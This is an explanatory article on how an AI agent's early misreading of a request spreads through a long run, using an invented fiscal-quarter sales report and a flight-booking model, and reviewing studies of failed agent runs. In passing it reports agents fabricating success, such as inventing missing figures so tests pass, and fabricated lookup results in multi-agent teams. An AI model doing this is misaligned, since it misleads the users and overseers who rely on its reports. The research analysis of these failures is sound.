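# How an early misreading spreads through a long AI agent run

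## What an early misreading is

An early misreading is a wrong interpretation of a user's request that an AI agent forms near the start of a long task and then works from. Often nothing crashes, and the agent produces internally consistent work that answers a question the user did not ask.

### Agents, steps and working state

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database, and reading each result before it chooses the next action. Hannah Moran of Anthropic gave a shorter definition at a company workshop: "Agents are models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025).

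Anthropic explains the loop to developers with a small example. A user asks an agent to fix the failing tests for a file. The model first requests the command that runs the tests, and the software around the model runs it and returns three failures. The model reads the two files involved, then edits one and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The loop ends when the model writes a message that contains no tool request.

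A step is one pass through this loop, made up of some reasoning, an action and its result. All the steps on one task make up a run, which many papers call a trajectory. Anthropic uses "turn" for a single step, while *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, uses it for everything between the user's message and the agent's reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls.

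The model retains nothing from one step to the next, so the software around it, called the harness, appends each tool request and result to the prompt and sends the whole text back. The prompt therefore grows during the run. When it nears the limit on how much text the model can take in, the harness replaces older material with a shorter version, which developers call compaction. As the prompt grows and is compacted, the agent carries forward its working state, which consists of its interpretation of the task, its plan, its notes and summaries, and the work it has made so far.

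Working state can differ from the record of what people actually said. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, draw the line precisely for conversations. An assistant helping someone choose a flight asks about departure times, and the user answers "Not before 6 p.m." The assistant notes that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. The history now holds the right words and the working state holds the wrong meaning. In a simplified version of their notation, each exchange i adds a constraint cᵢ(x), equal to 1 if flight x fits it and 0 if not. The flights still open after i exchanges are

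Oᵢ = {x : c₁(x) = c₂(x) = … = cᵢ(x) = 1}.

Once a single constraint gives 0 for the flight the user wants, that flight is out of the set. Later constraints cannot bring it back, however accurate, because constraints only remove candidates. Agents are less rigid than this model. The user's original words usually stay in the prompt for a while, and an agent can drop the bad constraint if it has some reason to reread them.

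### A report on the wrong quarter

The following example is invented, but it is based on a sentence in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). That sentence describes a hypothetical agent that spends 30 actions on the wrong table for a quarterly report because it assumed calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal ones.

In early November a sales director asks an agent to prepare the third-quarter sales report by region and compare it with the second quarter. The company's financial year begins on 1 February, so its third quarter runs from 1 August to 31 October. Everyone in the department knows this, and the director does not mention it. At step 1 the agent lists the data it can reach. At step 2 it writes a plan that begins "Q3 = 1 July to 30 September, Q2 = 1 April to 30 June". In steps 3 to 5 it connects to the database and checks the layout of the sales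 table. It spends the remaining 35 steps on the report.

| Steps | What the agent builds | How it agrees with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 6–12 | A database query for sales from 1 April to 30 September, split at 1 July | Uses the dates in the plan |
| 13–20 | Tables of sales by region for each quarter | Totals match the query's output |
| 21–27 | Charts that label July, August and September as Q3 | Bars match the tables |
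| 28–34 | Tests: three full months per quarter, no sale outside the dates, regions add up to the company total | All pass |
| 35–40 | A written summary: sales rose 5% from Q2 to Q3 | The figure follows from the tables |

Suppose the company's monthly sales from April to October, in millions of dollars, were 3.2, 3.3, 3.5, 4.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.6. Sales rise 5% between the two calendar quarters, from 10.0 in April to June to 10.5 in July to September. They fall 10% between the two fiscal quarters, from 11.0 in May to July to 9.9 in August to October. The direction changes because July, the strongest month, is in the later calendar quarter but the earlier fiscal one. By using the wrong quarters, the agent reports the opposite of the true change even though its arithmetic is correct.

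The agent took the dates in the tests from its own plan, so the tests are not the independent safeguard they appear to be. They can show that the query follows the plan, but not that the plan has the wrong months.

### What counts as a misreading

Linguists and computer scientists studying human conversation worked out much of this idea. Hirst, McRoy and colleagues (1994), in *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings*, distinguished misunderstanding from not understanding. A listener who does not understand either finds no interpretation or cannot choose among several, and knows it. A listener who misunderstands has an interpretation that seems complete and correct but is not the one the speaker intended, and so has no reason to ask. If the agent's plan had contained the line "Q3: calendar or fiscal?", the agent would only have failed to understand, and asking the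 director could have settled it.

Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, requires the two meanings to differ by at least a threshold: d(M, M′) ≥ τ. M is the meaning the speaker intended, M′ is the meaning the listener reconstructed, d measures the distance between them, and τ is the point at which the difference becomes material. A difference is material if it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion. If the company's financial year began on 1 January, the agent's assumption would still have been unfounded, but it would not have been a misreading. Abbaschian gives no value for d or τ, so the formula makes the definition more precise but does not provide a way to score a run.

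Abbaschian's definition doesn't depend on detection, so the misreading exists from step 2, whether somebody notices it at step 3 or never. In the same account, any claim about what a speaker intended needs observable support, such as a later correction or the structure of the task. Someone who read the agent's log without knowing the company's calendar would have no grounds for marking step 2 as an error.

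"Third quarter" has two senses for any reader, and the agent misreads it only when it settles on the one the director did not mean. Gulati and colleagues distinguish four kinds of missing information: the goal (what to deliver), constraints (rules and thresholds), inputs (which data to use) and context (knowledge of the domain). The financial calendar is probably context, though here its absence changes what the agent should deliver. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A user asks a database agent to show "churned users", and the agent counts anyone who has not logged in for 30 days, although the organisation has its own definition of churn.

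An agent can also misread a request that leaves nothing out. In another of their cases, a robot is told to put a block in the "mismatching" bowl and puts it in the bowl of the same colour. It gets the main action right but misses the qualifier.

### Four errors that resemble it

Suppose the agent had written down August to October, as the director meant, but assumed that the sales table covered every region, when the company keeps its Asian sales in a separate system. The report would be wrong again, this time because of a false belief about the environment. *MemGen* (2025), a paper on agent memory, defines the two errors separately. "Demand misunderstanding" means misinterpreting the user's intent, so that the agent may solve the wrong problem. "False belief" means an inaccurate assumption about the environment, the user's state or the context of the task.

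*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a pure case of false belief. An agent has to notify several people about their invalid passwords through a company chat. It tries to open the conversation with Mark Johnson, but the attempt fails and the screen still shows Mike Chen, so the agent sends Mark's information to Mike. The agent understood its instructions throughout but was wrong about which conversation was open. A rough way to tell a misreading from a false belief is to ask whether the correction would come from the user or from a fresh look at the screen or the files. Needing the user suggests a misreading, though not every misreading needs the user. If the company's financial calendar had been in a shared folder, the agent that misread its instructions could have corrected itself without asking anybody.

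A misreading is different from a lack of skill. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of command-line coding agents, distinguishes a knowledge gap from a capability limitation, in which the agent picks a reasonable strategy but fails to execute it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives an example of poor execution. An agent was calculating the forecast error of a weather model, Aurora, over a grid of 240 longitudes and 121 latitudes. After an error message, it repaired one part of the formula but left 121 in the divisor where 240 belonged. Every error figure was therefore too large by a factor of √(240/121), about 1.41, and the agent reported 37.9 metres when the answer was about 26.9. Aurora still beat the rival forecast because both were inflated equally, and the agent's own review didn't catch the mistake. The mistake was as hard to notice as any misreading,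 but the agent was calculating the quantity the task called for, and explaining the task again would not have fixed the formula.

An agent can also start from a correct reading and lose it. Anthropic warns developers that compaction may not preserve specific instructions from early in a conversation. An agent can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its prompt. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a user who tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables, and the agent later proposes deleting an index on them. In the quarterly report, forgetting would make the query from step 6 cover August to October and the charts from step 21 cover July to September, which anyone who compared them would notice. A misreading at step 2 would not cause this mismatch, because both the query and the charts come after it.

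The remaining case is deliberate gaming. Suppose October's figures are missing from the database, and the agent invents them so that its tests pass. Zhao and colleagues call this sort of behaviour "fabricated success", in which the agent claims results or completion on fake evidence. We can call it deliberate if the run's record contains the right reading and then a step that departs from it to satisfy a check, without needing a theory of the agent's inner life. The finished report may look like an honest one, so the evidence has to come from the record, where the dates are correct and the October figures have no source.

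Published categories do not exactly match these distinctions. Zhao and colleagues define a "false premise" as an unverified assumption about the task or the environment, which covers both the calendar quarters and the missing Asian sales. Their "specification neglect" means ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement, so it covers both a qualifier that the agent missed at the start and one that it forgot at step 30. Any count of how often agents misread their tasks therefore depends on how the researchers defined their categories.

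### Local correctness

A step is locally correct when it is right given the agent's current reading of the request, though it may still be wrong given the request itself. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) write a task as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is the condition the outcome must satisfy, I is what must stay true along the way, A is the set of actions the agent may take, and B is its budget. In a misread run, the agent works towards a different condition, G′. Adding a filter for 1 July to the query is a sound step towards G′ but doesn't help achieve G. Connecting to the database in steps 3 to 5 helps with both. A reviewer who knew only G′ would find no mistake in steps 6 to 40.

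The same paper contrasts agents with conventional software on this point. An integrity check can confirm that nobody has altered a stored item, but that is not enough for an agent's notes. A perfectly preserved note may still be false, because its truth depends on its source and meaning. The harness could copy the line "Q3 = 1 July to 30 September" through forty prompts without losing a character, even if the line were wrong.

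Zhao and colleagues draw a related distinction between self-revealing failures, which are visible in the agent's own behaviour, and specification-relative ones, which an observer can recognise only by checking the behaviour against the requirement it violates. If an agent misreads its task but each step is correct on its own terms, the failure is specification-relative. The error in the quarterly report is even harder to recognise because the director's written request fits both readings, so an observer would also need the company's calendar. Wang, Bai and colleagues write that partial understanding early in a run "can appear locally successful" and hide the error until its effects have accumulated.

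### Why length matters

Someone who asks a chatbot for third-quarter sales and gets back "July to September: 10.5 million" can object at once if they meant different months. An agent's loop continues until the model writes a message to the user. The agent may be able to ask a question midway, and Anthropic's toolkit includes a tool for this, but the loop does not require it. The agent can therefore finish the whole run before anyone else sees how it interpreted the request.

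The number of steps is only part of this. Wang, Wen and colleagues use "long-horizon" only for tasks whose result depends on what the agent carries from one interaction to the next: the state it keeps, the links between its steps, and its recovery from earlier trouble. If an agent did forty separate look-ups, each answering its own question, misreading one would not affect the others. In the quarterly report, almost everything depends on one line of the plan. Gulati and colleagues use "commitment" for the share of actions so far that causally depend on a given piece of information. For the meaning of "quarter", commitment is 1 step in 5 when the agent has finished looking at the database, 8 in 12 when the query is done, and 36 in 40 when the director opens the report. An objection right after step 2 would have required changing one line of text. By step 40, it requires redoing the query,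 tables, charts, tests and summary, and the director may already have forwarded the summary to the board.

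## When decisive errors enter a run, and how many are misreadings

In the invented sales report example, the agent goes wrong at step 2 of 40. Zhao and colleagues looked for the step where real failed runs went wrong, using Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Each task has written instructions and automatic tests, and a run passes only if the files and programs at the end satisfy the tests.

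The researchers paired seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three harnesses (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2). They kept the 89 tasks they could compare across all 21 pairings. That gave 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed. They excluded runs that timed out or broke off, so the figures leave out agents that wandered until time ran out.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an annotation of each failed run, and two people then read the whole run and decided the final labels. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 for the causes of errors and at least 0.94 for their timing (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of this agreement may come from the draft, since both people worked from the same one.

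### Three marked times in a failed run

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run. The decisive error is the step they blamed for the failure after reading the whole run, and it may not be the agent's first mistake. Lock-in is the step after which they saw no further correct recovery. The first observable sign is the first visible evidence of trouble, such as an error message, though some runs have no such sign.

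In one GPT-5 run, the agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it tried to move into the repository's directory. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent made the decisive error of taking the lack of output to mean the command had worked. The annotators put lock-in at step 6, when the agent began building the whole site in the wrong directory. The first observable sign of the error came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository and got a message that there was no repository there.

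Half of the failed runs had reached their decisive error by step 7 and lock-in by about step 12. Among the runs that had an observable sign, it appeared at a median of about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through.

The median gap between decisive error and lock-in, which is the time an agent has to recover, was only one step, even though these two medians are five steps apart. The difference between two medians is not necessarily the median of the differences. Suppose five runs had decisive errors at steps 3, 6, 7, 10 and 11, and lock-in at steps 15, 20, 7, 11 and 12. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the gaps are 12, 14, 0, 1 and 1, with a median of 1. The two long gaps, which both follow early errors, raise the median lock-in step but do not change the median gap. The real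 gaps were similarly uneven. In 39.1% of the failed runs there was no gap, while in 239 runs, about a fifth, it was longer than ten steps.

Lock-in describes what the agent went on to do, so a short gap doesn't show that outside help would have come too late. An agent that never reconsiders locks in immediately, even if a message from the user could have corrected it ten steps later.

How early errors appear also depends on the task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) marked the first mistake in failed runs rather than the decisive error. In terminal tasks, the median first mistake came at step 7, and the median run length was 24 steps. In SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, the median first mistake came at step 14, and the median length was 23 steps. The marking rule may explain part of this difference, because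 it counts only steps in which the agent commits to something. If an agent spends ten steps reading code, its first mistake cannot be marked in any of them.

The agreement on step 7 for terminal tasks is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because both teams drew on CodeTracer, a released collection of runs that supplied 71.4% of the data for Zhao and colleagues. The teams disagree about whether every failed run has a decisive mistake. Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs.

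### What caused the decisive errors

The annotators gave each decisive error one root cause. The last column of this table is a rough judgement of whether a misread request could fall under each cause, and is not part of their scheme.

| Root cause | What happened | Share of failed runs | Could include a misread request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | The agent acted on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% | Yes, if the assumption was about the task |
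| Knowledge gap | It lacked knowledge of the domain, a tool or a programming interface | 24.0% | Occasionally |
| Specification neglect | It ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% | Yes, if it never took the requirement in |
| Capability limitation | It chose a reasonable strategy but carried it out badly | 8.8% | No |
| Environment blocker | Something outside its control stopped it | 8.8% | No |
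| Output misreading | It misunderstood a command's output or an error message | 4.4% | No |
| Ignored signal | It continued despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% | Occasionally |
| Premature action | It acted before making basic checks | 3.7% | Occasionally |
| Other | | 0.6% | Unknown |

Zhao and colleagues group false premises, specification neglect, output misreading, ignored signals and premature action as "epistemic" errors. In these cases the agent had information that would have let it avoid the error, but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. Epistemic errors caused 57.9% of the failures overall, but between 44% and 80% across the 21 pairings of model and harness, so the mix of causes in one system does not reliably predict the mix in another.

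In the paper's example of a false premise, an agent had to create a shared directory at a particular location. It tried a command beginning with "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights, but the computer could not find sudo. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory and built it somewhere else. It had not misunderstood the user, because it knew which location the user wanted. The website run also failed because of a false belief about the environment, so neither of the two runs that the paper describes at length contains a misreading in the sense used here.

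### Faults in teams of agents

Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents divide up a task. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which teams of agents try to answer research questions. A separate instance of Claude read each run and recorded its origin, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure.

In the Who&When runs, the median origin of the decisive error was 0.18 of the way through. Most of these runs came from CaptainAgent, whose runs had a median of 9 steps, and the rest came from Magentic-One, whose runs had a median of 33. In a run of median length, 0.18 would be around step 2 for CaptainAgent and step 6 for Magentic-One.

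No people repeated the annotation, but Who&When includes human labels for the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, the plan or the team's list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the human label marked the step where an agent acted on it. In the sales report, a similar disagreement would have Claude choosing the plan at step 2 and the human annotators choosing the first query built on it, at step 6.

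In 40 of the 95 runs, the origin was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In 25 it was a fabrication, such as a result for a lookup that never happened, and in 10 an agent misread or dropped something it had observed. The origins of the remaining 20 were 8 coordination faults, 7 faults in the interface to a tool, 4 defective briefs and 1 fault in the environment.

In 10 CaptainAgent runs, spread across these kinds, the manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. The agents that produced the answer never saw the real question, so even if they read their instructions perfectly, the user got an answer to a different question. These runs are the closest examples in this study of a misreading that spreads, although the categories do not distinguish a manager that misunderstood the question from one that understood it but passed it on badly.

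### What these figures allow

Neither study counts misreadings of the request separately. In the terminal runs, they most likely fall under false premises and specification neglect, which together account for 45.6% of failures. Misreadings under these two headings could make up anywhere from 0% to 45.6% of failures, because a false premise may concern the environment rather than the instructions, and an agent may understand a requirement but later forget or ignore it. Neither extreme is believable, but the published categories cannot narrow the range.

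Even the upper figure is slightly uncertain, because an annotator could reasonably call the sales agent's ignorance of the company's financial calendar a knowledge gap rather than a misreading. For the multi-agent runs, the 10 garbled tasks make up about 11% of failures, and any number of the 40 wrong decisions could also be misreadings.

More detailed categories do not automatically solve this. Wang, Bai and colleagues have separate headings for misunderstood instructions and false assumptions, but they list the robot that should have used the "mismatching" bowl under both, once for failing to interpret the word "mismatching" and once for assuming that the task was the more common matching one. Both descriptions are accurate, so researchers who allow only one cause per run have to pick one.

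### A direct count

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, come closer to measuring how many decisive errors are misreadings. They labelled 170 failed runs by hand, giving each one category based on the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. One category covers agents that misinterpret the user's goal or constraints and so plan wrongly. Another covers agents that could not complete the task because they lacked information at that point. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

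| Type of task | Failed runs | Misread goal or constraints | Incomplete information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service for a shop (τ-bench) | 39 | 6 | 13 |
| Diagnosing cloud-service incidents (Flash) | 42 | 0 | 8 |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 4 | 0 |
| Runs from two earlier collections | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 170 | 13 (8%) | 21 (12%) |

Some of the 21 agents with incomplete information may have guessed wrongly, which would also be a misreading, while others may have got stuck. Counting all 21 as misreadings would raise the total from 8% to 20%. The zero for cloud incidents is unsurprising because those agents follow a written troubleshooting guide and have little to interpret.

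Three annotators agreed well on a sample of 30 runs, with a mean kappa of 0.89. However, the paper defines the first category as the agent misinterpreting the user's goal, then contradicts this in a later passage by describing it as the agent forming the wrong plan from a correct understanding of the goal. If the annotators sometimes followed the second description, the true number of misreadings in that column is below 13.

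### When users correct the agent

Benchmark authors usually write instructions whose results an automatic test can mark, which leaves less room for misunderstanding than an ordinary request. For ordinary requests, the best evidence comes from logs of people's sessions with coding agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 such sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The correction is evidence of what the developer meant, which a benchmark log often lacks.

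GPT-5.4 extracted and labelled the episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% of those genuine. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of all episodes, or roughly one such episode for every five sessions. An episode could have more than one label, so the labels' shares add up to more than 100%.

This study also correctly separates misreading the request from misreading the environment. Its label for agents that misdiagnosed the code or the state of the system applied to 11.56% of episodes, so misread requests were more than twice as common as misread projects. In the largest group, at 38.33%, agents violated a constraint that the developer had stated explicitly. The researchers attributed most of these violations to agents failing to follow an instruction they had clearly received.

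In 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes, the developer had left an important gap in the request. One developer asked for "pagination", which, like "third quarter", could be read two ways. The developer meant separate pages with buttons to move between them, but the agent built a page that keeps loading more items as the user scrolls.

These are shares of complaints, so they are hard to compare with shares of failed runs. A developer may correct a misreading within a minute, and the session may then go well. But a misreading that nobody notices never enters the data. The sales director would appear in such a log only after noticing that the charts began in July. The figures also don't measure how early in a session the misreading occurred, or how much work the agent had built on it.

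In the Claude Code sessions studied in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, whereas the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Most of that pushback may not involve a misreading, since it includes reports that the code doesn't work. But when the researchers read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, work entirely unrelated to the request was one of the two most common problems. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from an earlier release of the SWE-chat dataset, so the two studies overlap.

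### Newer models and different tasks

The models in the terminal study date from 2025, and the shop runs in the direct count used the still older GPT-4o. Newer measurements cover other kinds of task. In the biology part of their study, Rahman and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the 38 failed runs, the median first mistake came at step 2.5 and the median run lasted 9.5 steps. This again places the first mistake about a quarter of the way through, though the sample is small and the runs are short.

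The share of failures that are misreadings seems to depend at least as much on the choice of tasks as on the age of the model. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents on websites with unclear references and requests that change partway through. For two of its four models, Terra and DeepSeek, errors about what the user wanted made up 45.7% of failures in the online setting. That figure includes agents that kept pursuing the old target after the user had changed the request, which is a different problem from an early misreading. *ElderBench* (2026) tests phone agents on indirect and vague requests that older adults might make. Of 63 failed runs by one agent, 57.1% involved a misunderstood intent or a search for a function that the agent could not use.

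*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) took the opposite approach, altering the web environment, and got the opposite result. False beliefs were the most common class of failure for every text-based agent. The tests included GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. Those agents fell for misleading signs of success, as one would expect when the difficulty lies in the website rather than the request.

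Only the coding sessions show a trend over time. Tang and colleagues found that episodes of pushback became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026. The share of those episodes that involved misread intent did not change significantly in code editors or on the command line, analysed separately. Agents seem to be drawing fewer complaints overall, without having improved more at working out what people mean than at other things.

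A reasonable guess is that misreadings cause 5% to 20% of failed runs on tasks with full written instructions. This guess rests mainly on 170 runs by older agents. The sales director's one-line request is more like the coding sessions, where about a quarter of complaints involve a misreading, so misreadings may cause a higher share of failures on requests like that one.

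## How later steps build on a wrong reading

An agent that misreads one thing can understand everything else correctly and still have no chance of delivering what the user wanted. The flight example from Morosini and colleagues, in which the assistant recorded "Not before 6 p.m." as "before 6 p.m.", can be extended to show this.

### One wrong constraint among correct ones

The full model has two versions of each constraint. Write cᵢ* for the constraint that the user meant in exchange i, and cᵢ for the one that the assistant recorded. If t(x) is the departure time of flight x, then

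c₁*(x) = 1 when t(x) ≥ 18:00, but c₁(x) = 1 when t(x) < 18:00.

The flight the user wants meets every constraint the user intended, but it may fail one the assistant recorded. Suppose the assistant has six flights to choose from.

| Flight | Departs | Route | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 09:10 | Direct | $140 |
| B | 13:00 | One stop | $120 |
| C | 16:45 | Direct | $190 |
| D | 18:20 | Direct | $170 |
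| E | 19:30 | One stop | $130 |
| F | 20:15 | Direct | $260 |

Only Flight D suits the user, who then asks for a direct flight and later for a price under $200. The assistant understands both requests.

| The user's constraint | Flights left on the right reading | Flights left in the working state |
|---|---|---|
| Not before 6 p.m. | D, E, F | A, B, C |
| Direct | D, F | A, C |
| Under $200 | D | A, C |

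The two sets have nothing in common after the first exchange, and later constraints can't change that. The assistant records the last two constraints correctly, but they only help it choose among the wrong flights. If it offers flight C and the user refuses, the assistant can tell that C is wrong but not which of its three notes is wrong, and it may offer A instead. Morosini and colleagues designed a repair method for this situation.

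The assistant could discover the contradiction on its own only if it ran out of flights. If A and C had each cost $250, no flights would have been left after the third exchange, and the assistant would have had a reason to question its notes. It is less likely to run out with a full timetable, since some morning flight will probably meet any ordinary set of requirements. An agent asked for a written report is even less likely to notice a misreading, because it can produce a report under almost any reading of the request.

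### What carries a reading forward

An agent writes its reading into many things that later steps use, rather than keeping a tidy list of constraints. The table shows how this could happen in the sales report, where the agent took "third quarter" to mean July to September but the director meant August to October.

| Carrier | What it contains | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Q3 = 1 July to 30 September" | The agent copies the dates into its query |
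| Notes | "Dates settled, data complete" | The agent sees no need to look at the dates again |
| Code | A query that splits sales at 1 July | Every table and chart uses its output |
| Tests | A rule that no sale may fall outside April to September | The tests approve the wrong report |
| Summary of earlier steps | "Comparing July–September with April–June" | The agent works from the summary once the harness has removed the older text |
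| Message to another agent | "Chart July–September sales by region" | The second agent draws exactly that |

Anyone who compares the plan with the director's request can see that the agent chose the dates itself. This is harder to see in the code, where 1 July looks like any other setting. A correct report would fail the tests because it includes October, which breaks their rule about dates. If the agent began to doubt its reading at step 35 and tried August to October, the failed test would look like evidence that the original dates were right.

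Summaries and messages can be worse, because they may replace the request. An agent that rereads "third quarter" might notice that the phrase is ambiguous. A second agent that receives only "July to September" would have no reason to object, even if it knew the company's calendar, because those dates are unambiguous.

A belief spread like this from one step to the next in the sudo run that Zhao and colleagues recorded. The agent's first command failed because the computer had no sudo. At step 2, the agent combined two commands, which would create the shared directory and, if that worked, use sudo to add a group of users. The computer again returned an error that sudo could not be found.

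In a command of this form, the second half runs only if the first half succeeds, so the sudo error meant that the directory now existed. But at step 3 the agent wrote that it lacked permission to create the directory, and moved to a temporary folder. The same thing happened there, and it concluded that it was blocked in both places. It spent steps 5 to 10 building the directory in its home folder and setting the owner, group and access rules. It then checked the access rules, which were all correct. The output also showed that the home folder belonged to the administrator account, so the agent probably had full rights from the start.

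This was a false belief about the environment, and checking the original location would have corrected it. The later steps still follow the same pattern as after a misreading. Each is a reasonable response to having no permission, and the final check covers the rules on the directory but not whether it is the right directory.

The best counts of how far an error travels come from 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed. In 74 of them, agents kept the wrong information and used it again. The researchers counted each such reuse between the original fault and the failure as a hop, and found a median of 5 hops, with a range of 2 to 8. The error passed through one kind of state, such as an agent's beliefs, a message or a file, in 10 runs, two kinds in 42, and three or more in 43. Typically, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it.

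In the Who&When runs, the median gap between a misread observation and the failure was 8.5 steps, compared with 6 for a wrong decision and 5 for a fabrication. Wang, Wen and colleagues suggest that other agents usually accept and report an invented fact within a few turns, whereas a misread observation stays in use for longer before it surfaces.

Fabrications may have travelled less far only because most of them occurred in runs that ended sooner. The paper's percentages imply that 23 of the 25 fabrications came from CaptainAgent, whose runs are short. Across all kinds of fault, the median distance from origin to failure was 5 steps in CaptainAgent and 18 in Magentic-One. The figure for misread observations comes from only 10 runs. It is also weak evidence of how far a misread request would travel, because these agents misread a web page or a tool's output.

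### Early answers in conversations

Much of the controlled evidence on early assumptions comes from conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) started with 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing a program or querying a database. They cut each instruction into pieces, and a language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per message.

One of their examples is a school maths problem. The user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then explains in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting arrives will give 3 hours. The right answer is 5, because Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour and so gains only 12.

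Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction came one piece at a time than when it came all at once. Rewording the instruction into pieces explains little of this drop, because models that received the same pieces together in one list kept 95% of their score with the original wording.

In the programming and maths tasks, models that first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9 out of 100, while those that waited until the last fifth averaged 64.4. Laban and Hayashi think that a premature answer contains guesses, which the model fails to drop when the user's later messages contradict them.

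This comparison doesn't prove that waiting helps, since the models chose when to answer. The design may also have created part of the gap. A conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so a successful first attempt always came in the last turn. That would put many successes in the "late" group even if waiting had no effect.

The length of the answers is a better sign that models build on their early attempts. The programs that passed were 27% longer when the instruction came in pieces than when it came all at once. Patching a first attempt would explain the extra code, since a model that started again once it had all the information should have no reason to write more.

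Another test better isolates the effect of the earlier exchanges. At the end of some conversations, the simulated user restated every piece of the instruction in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, up from 59.1 without the restatement, but it scored 90.9 when it received the list of pieces with no prior conversation. It had the same information in both cases, so the remaining 14-point difference is a fair estimate of how much the earlier exchanges lowered its score. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference was about 18 points.

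### Whether the early guess is the mistake

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis. They argue that an early guess is a reasonable response to an incomplete request, particularly from a model trained to be helpful and avoid evasive replies. A person who asks a vague question often wants a provisional answer. The paper attributes the fault to the exchange between user and model. The simulated user contributes by never correcting a wrong assumption, and the model may then treat the user's next message as agreement with what it just said.

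They express the argument as a formula:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over possible intents I.

P(I | C) describes how well the model can infer the user's intent, I, from the conversation so far, C. P(R | I) describes how well its response, R, carries out the request once the intent is clear. Liu and colleagues argue that only P(I | C) gets worse when the user gives an instruction in pieces. A larger model doesn't solve this, because it cannot recover information the user has not given. It defaults to what an average user would mean.

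The drop persisted in the newer models that Liu and colleagues tested. GPT-5.2's score fell from 92.7% to 48.5%, and the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. The researchers then added a mediator, a language model that rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request and passes it to the model doing the task. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6% and DeepSeek's to 81.9%.

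The argument about missing information is weaker for the last turn than for the early ones, because by then the user has usually revealed every piece. Models do well when they receive the same pieces in a list, so the information is sufficient. With the mediator, the model doing the task receives a clear request and also starts without its own earlier answers, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the gain.

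The two papers are compatible on the main point here, because a model that was right to guess at the first message can still be wrong to keep that guess after the fourth. The criticism of the simulated users is fair for chat, since logs of coding sessions show that real developers often object. It applies less to a long agent run, because the sales agent receives no objections between the request and the finished report. The percentages still don't apply to the sales agent, because it has all its instructions from the start and learns from files and databases as it works.

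### Newer models in conversation

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and tried to isolate the effect of a model's own earlier replies. In about a third of cases, the model did clearly worse when the instruction came in pieces. The researchers then replaced all the earlier replies in the finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

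The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. Most replacements changed nothing. Some of the improvements may be due to chance, since they made about six attempts per conversation.

Removing all of a model's earlier replies should have helped more if most of them were harmful. Most likely, a few replies do damage while others contain useful work, so deleting them all loses about as much as it gains. The result also suggests that much of the drop has another cause. Even without its earlier replies, the model still has to assemble the request from several messages.

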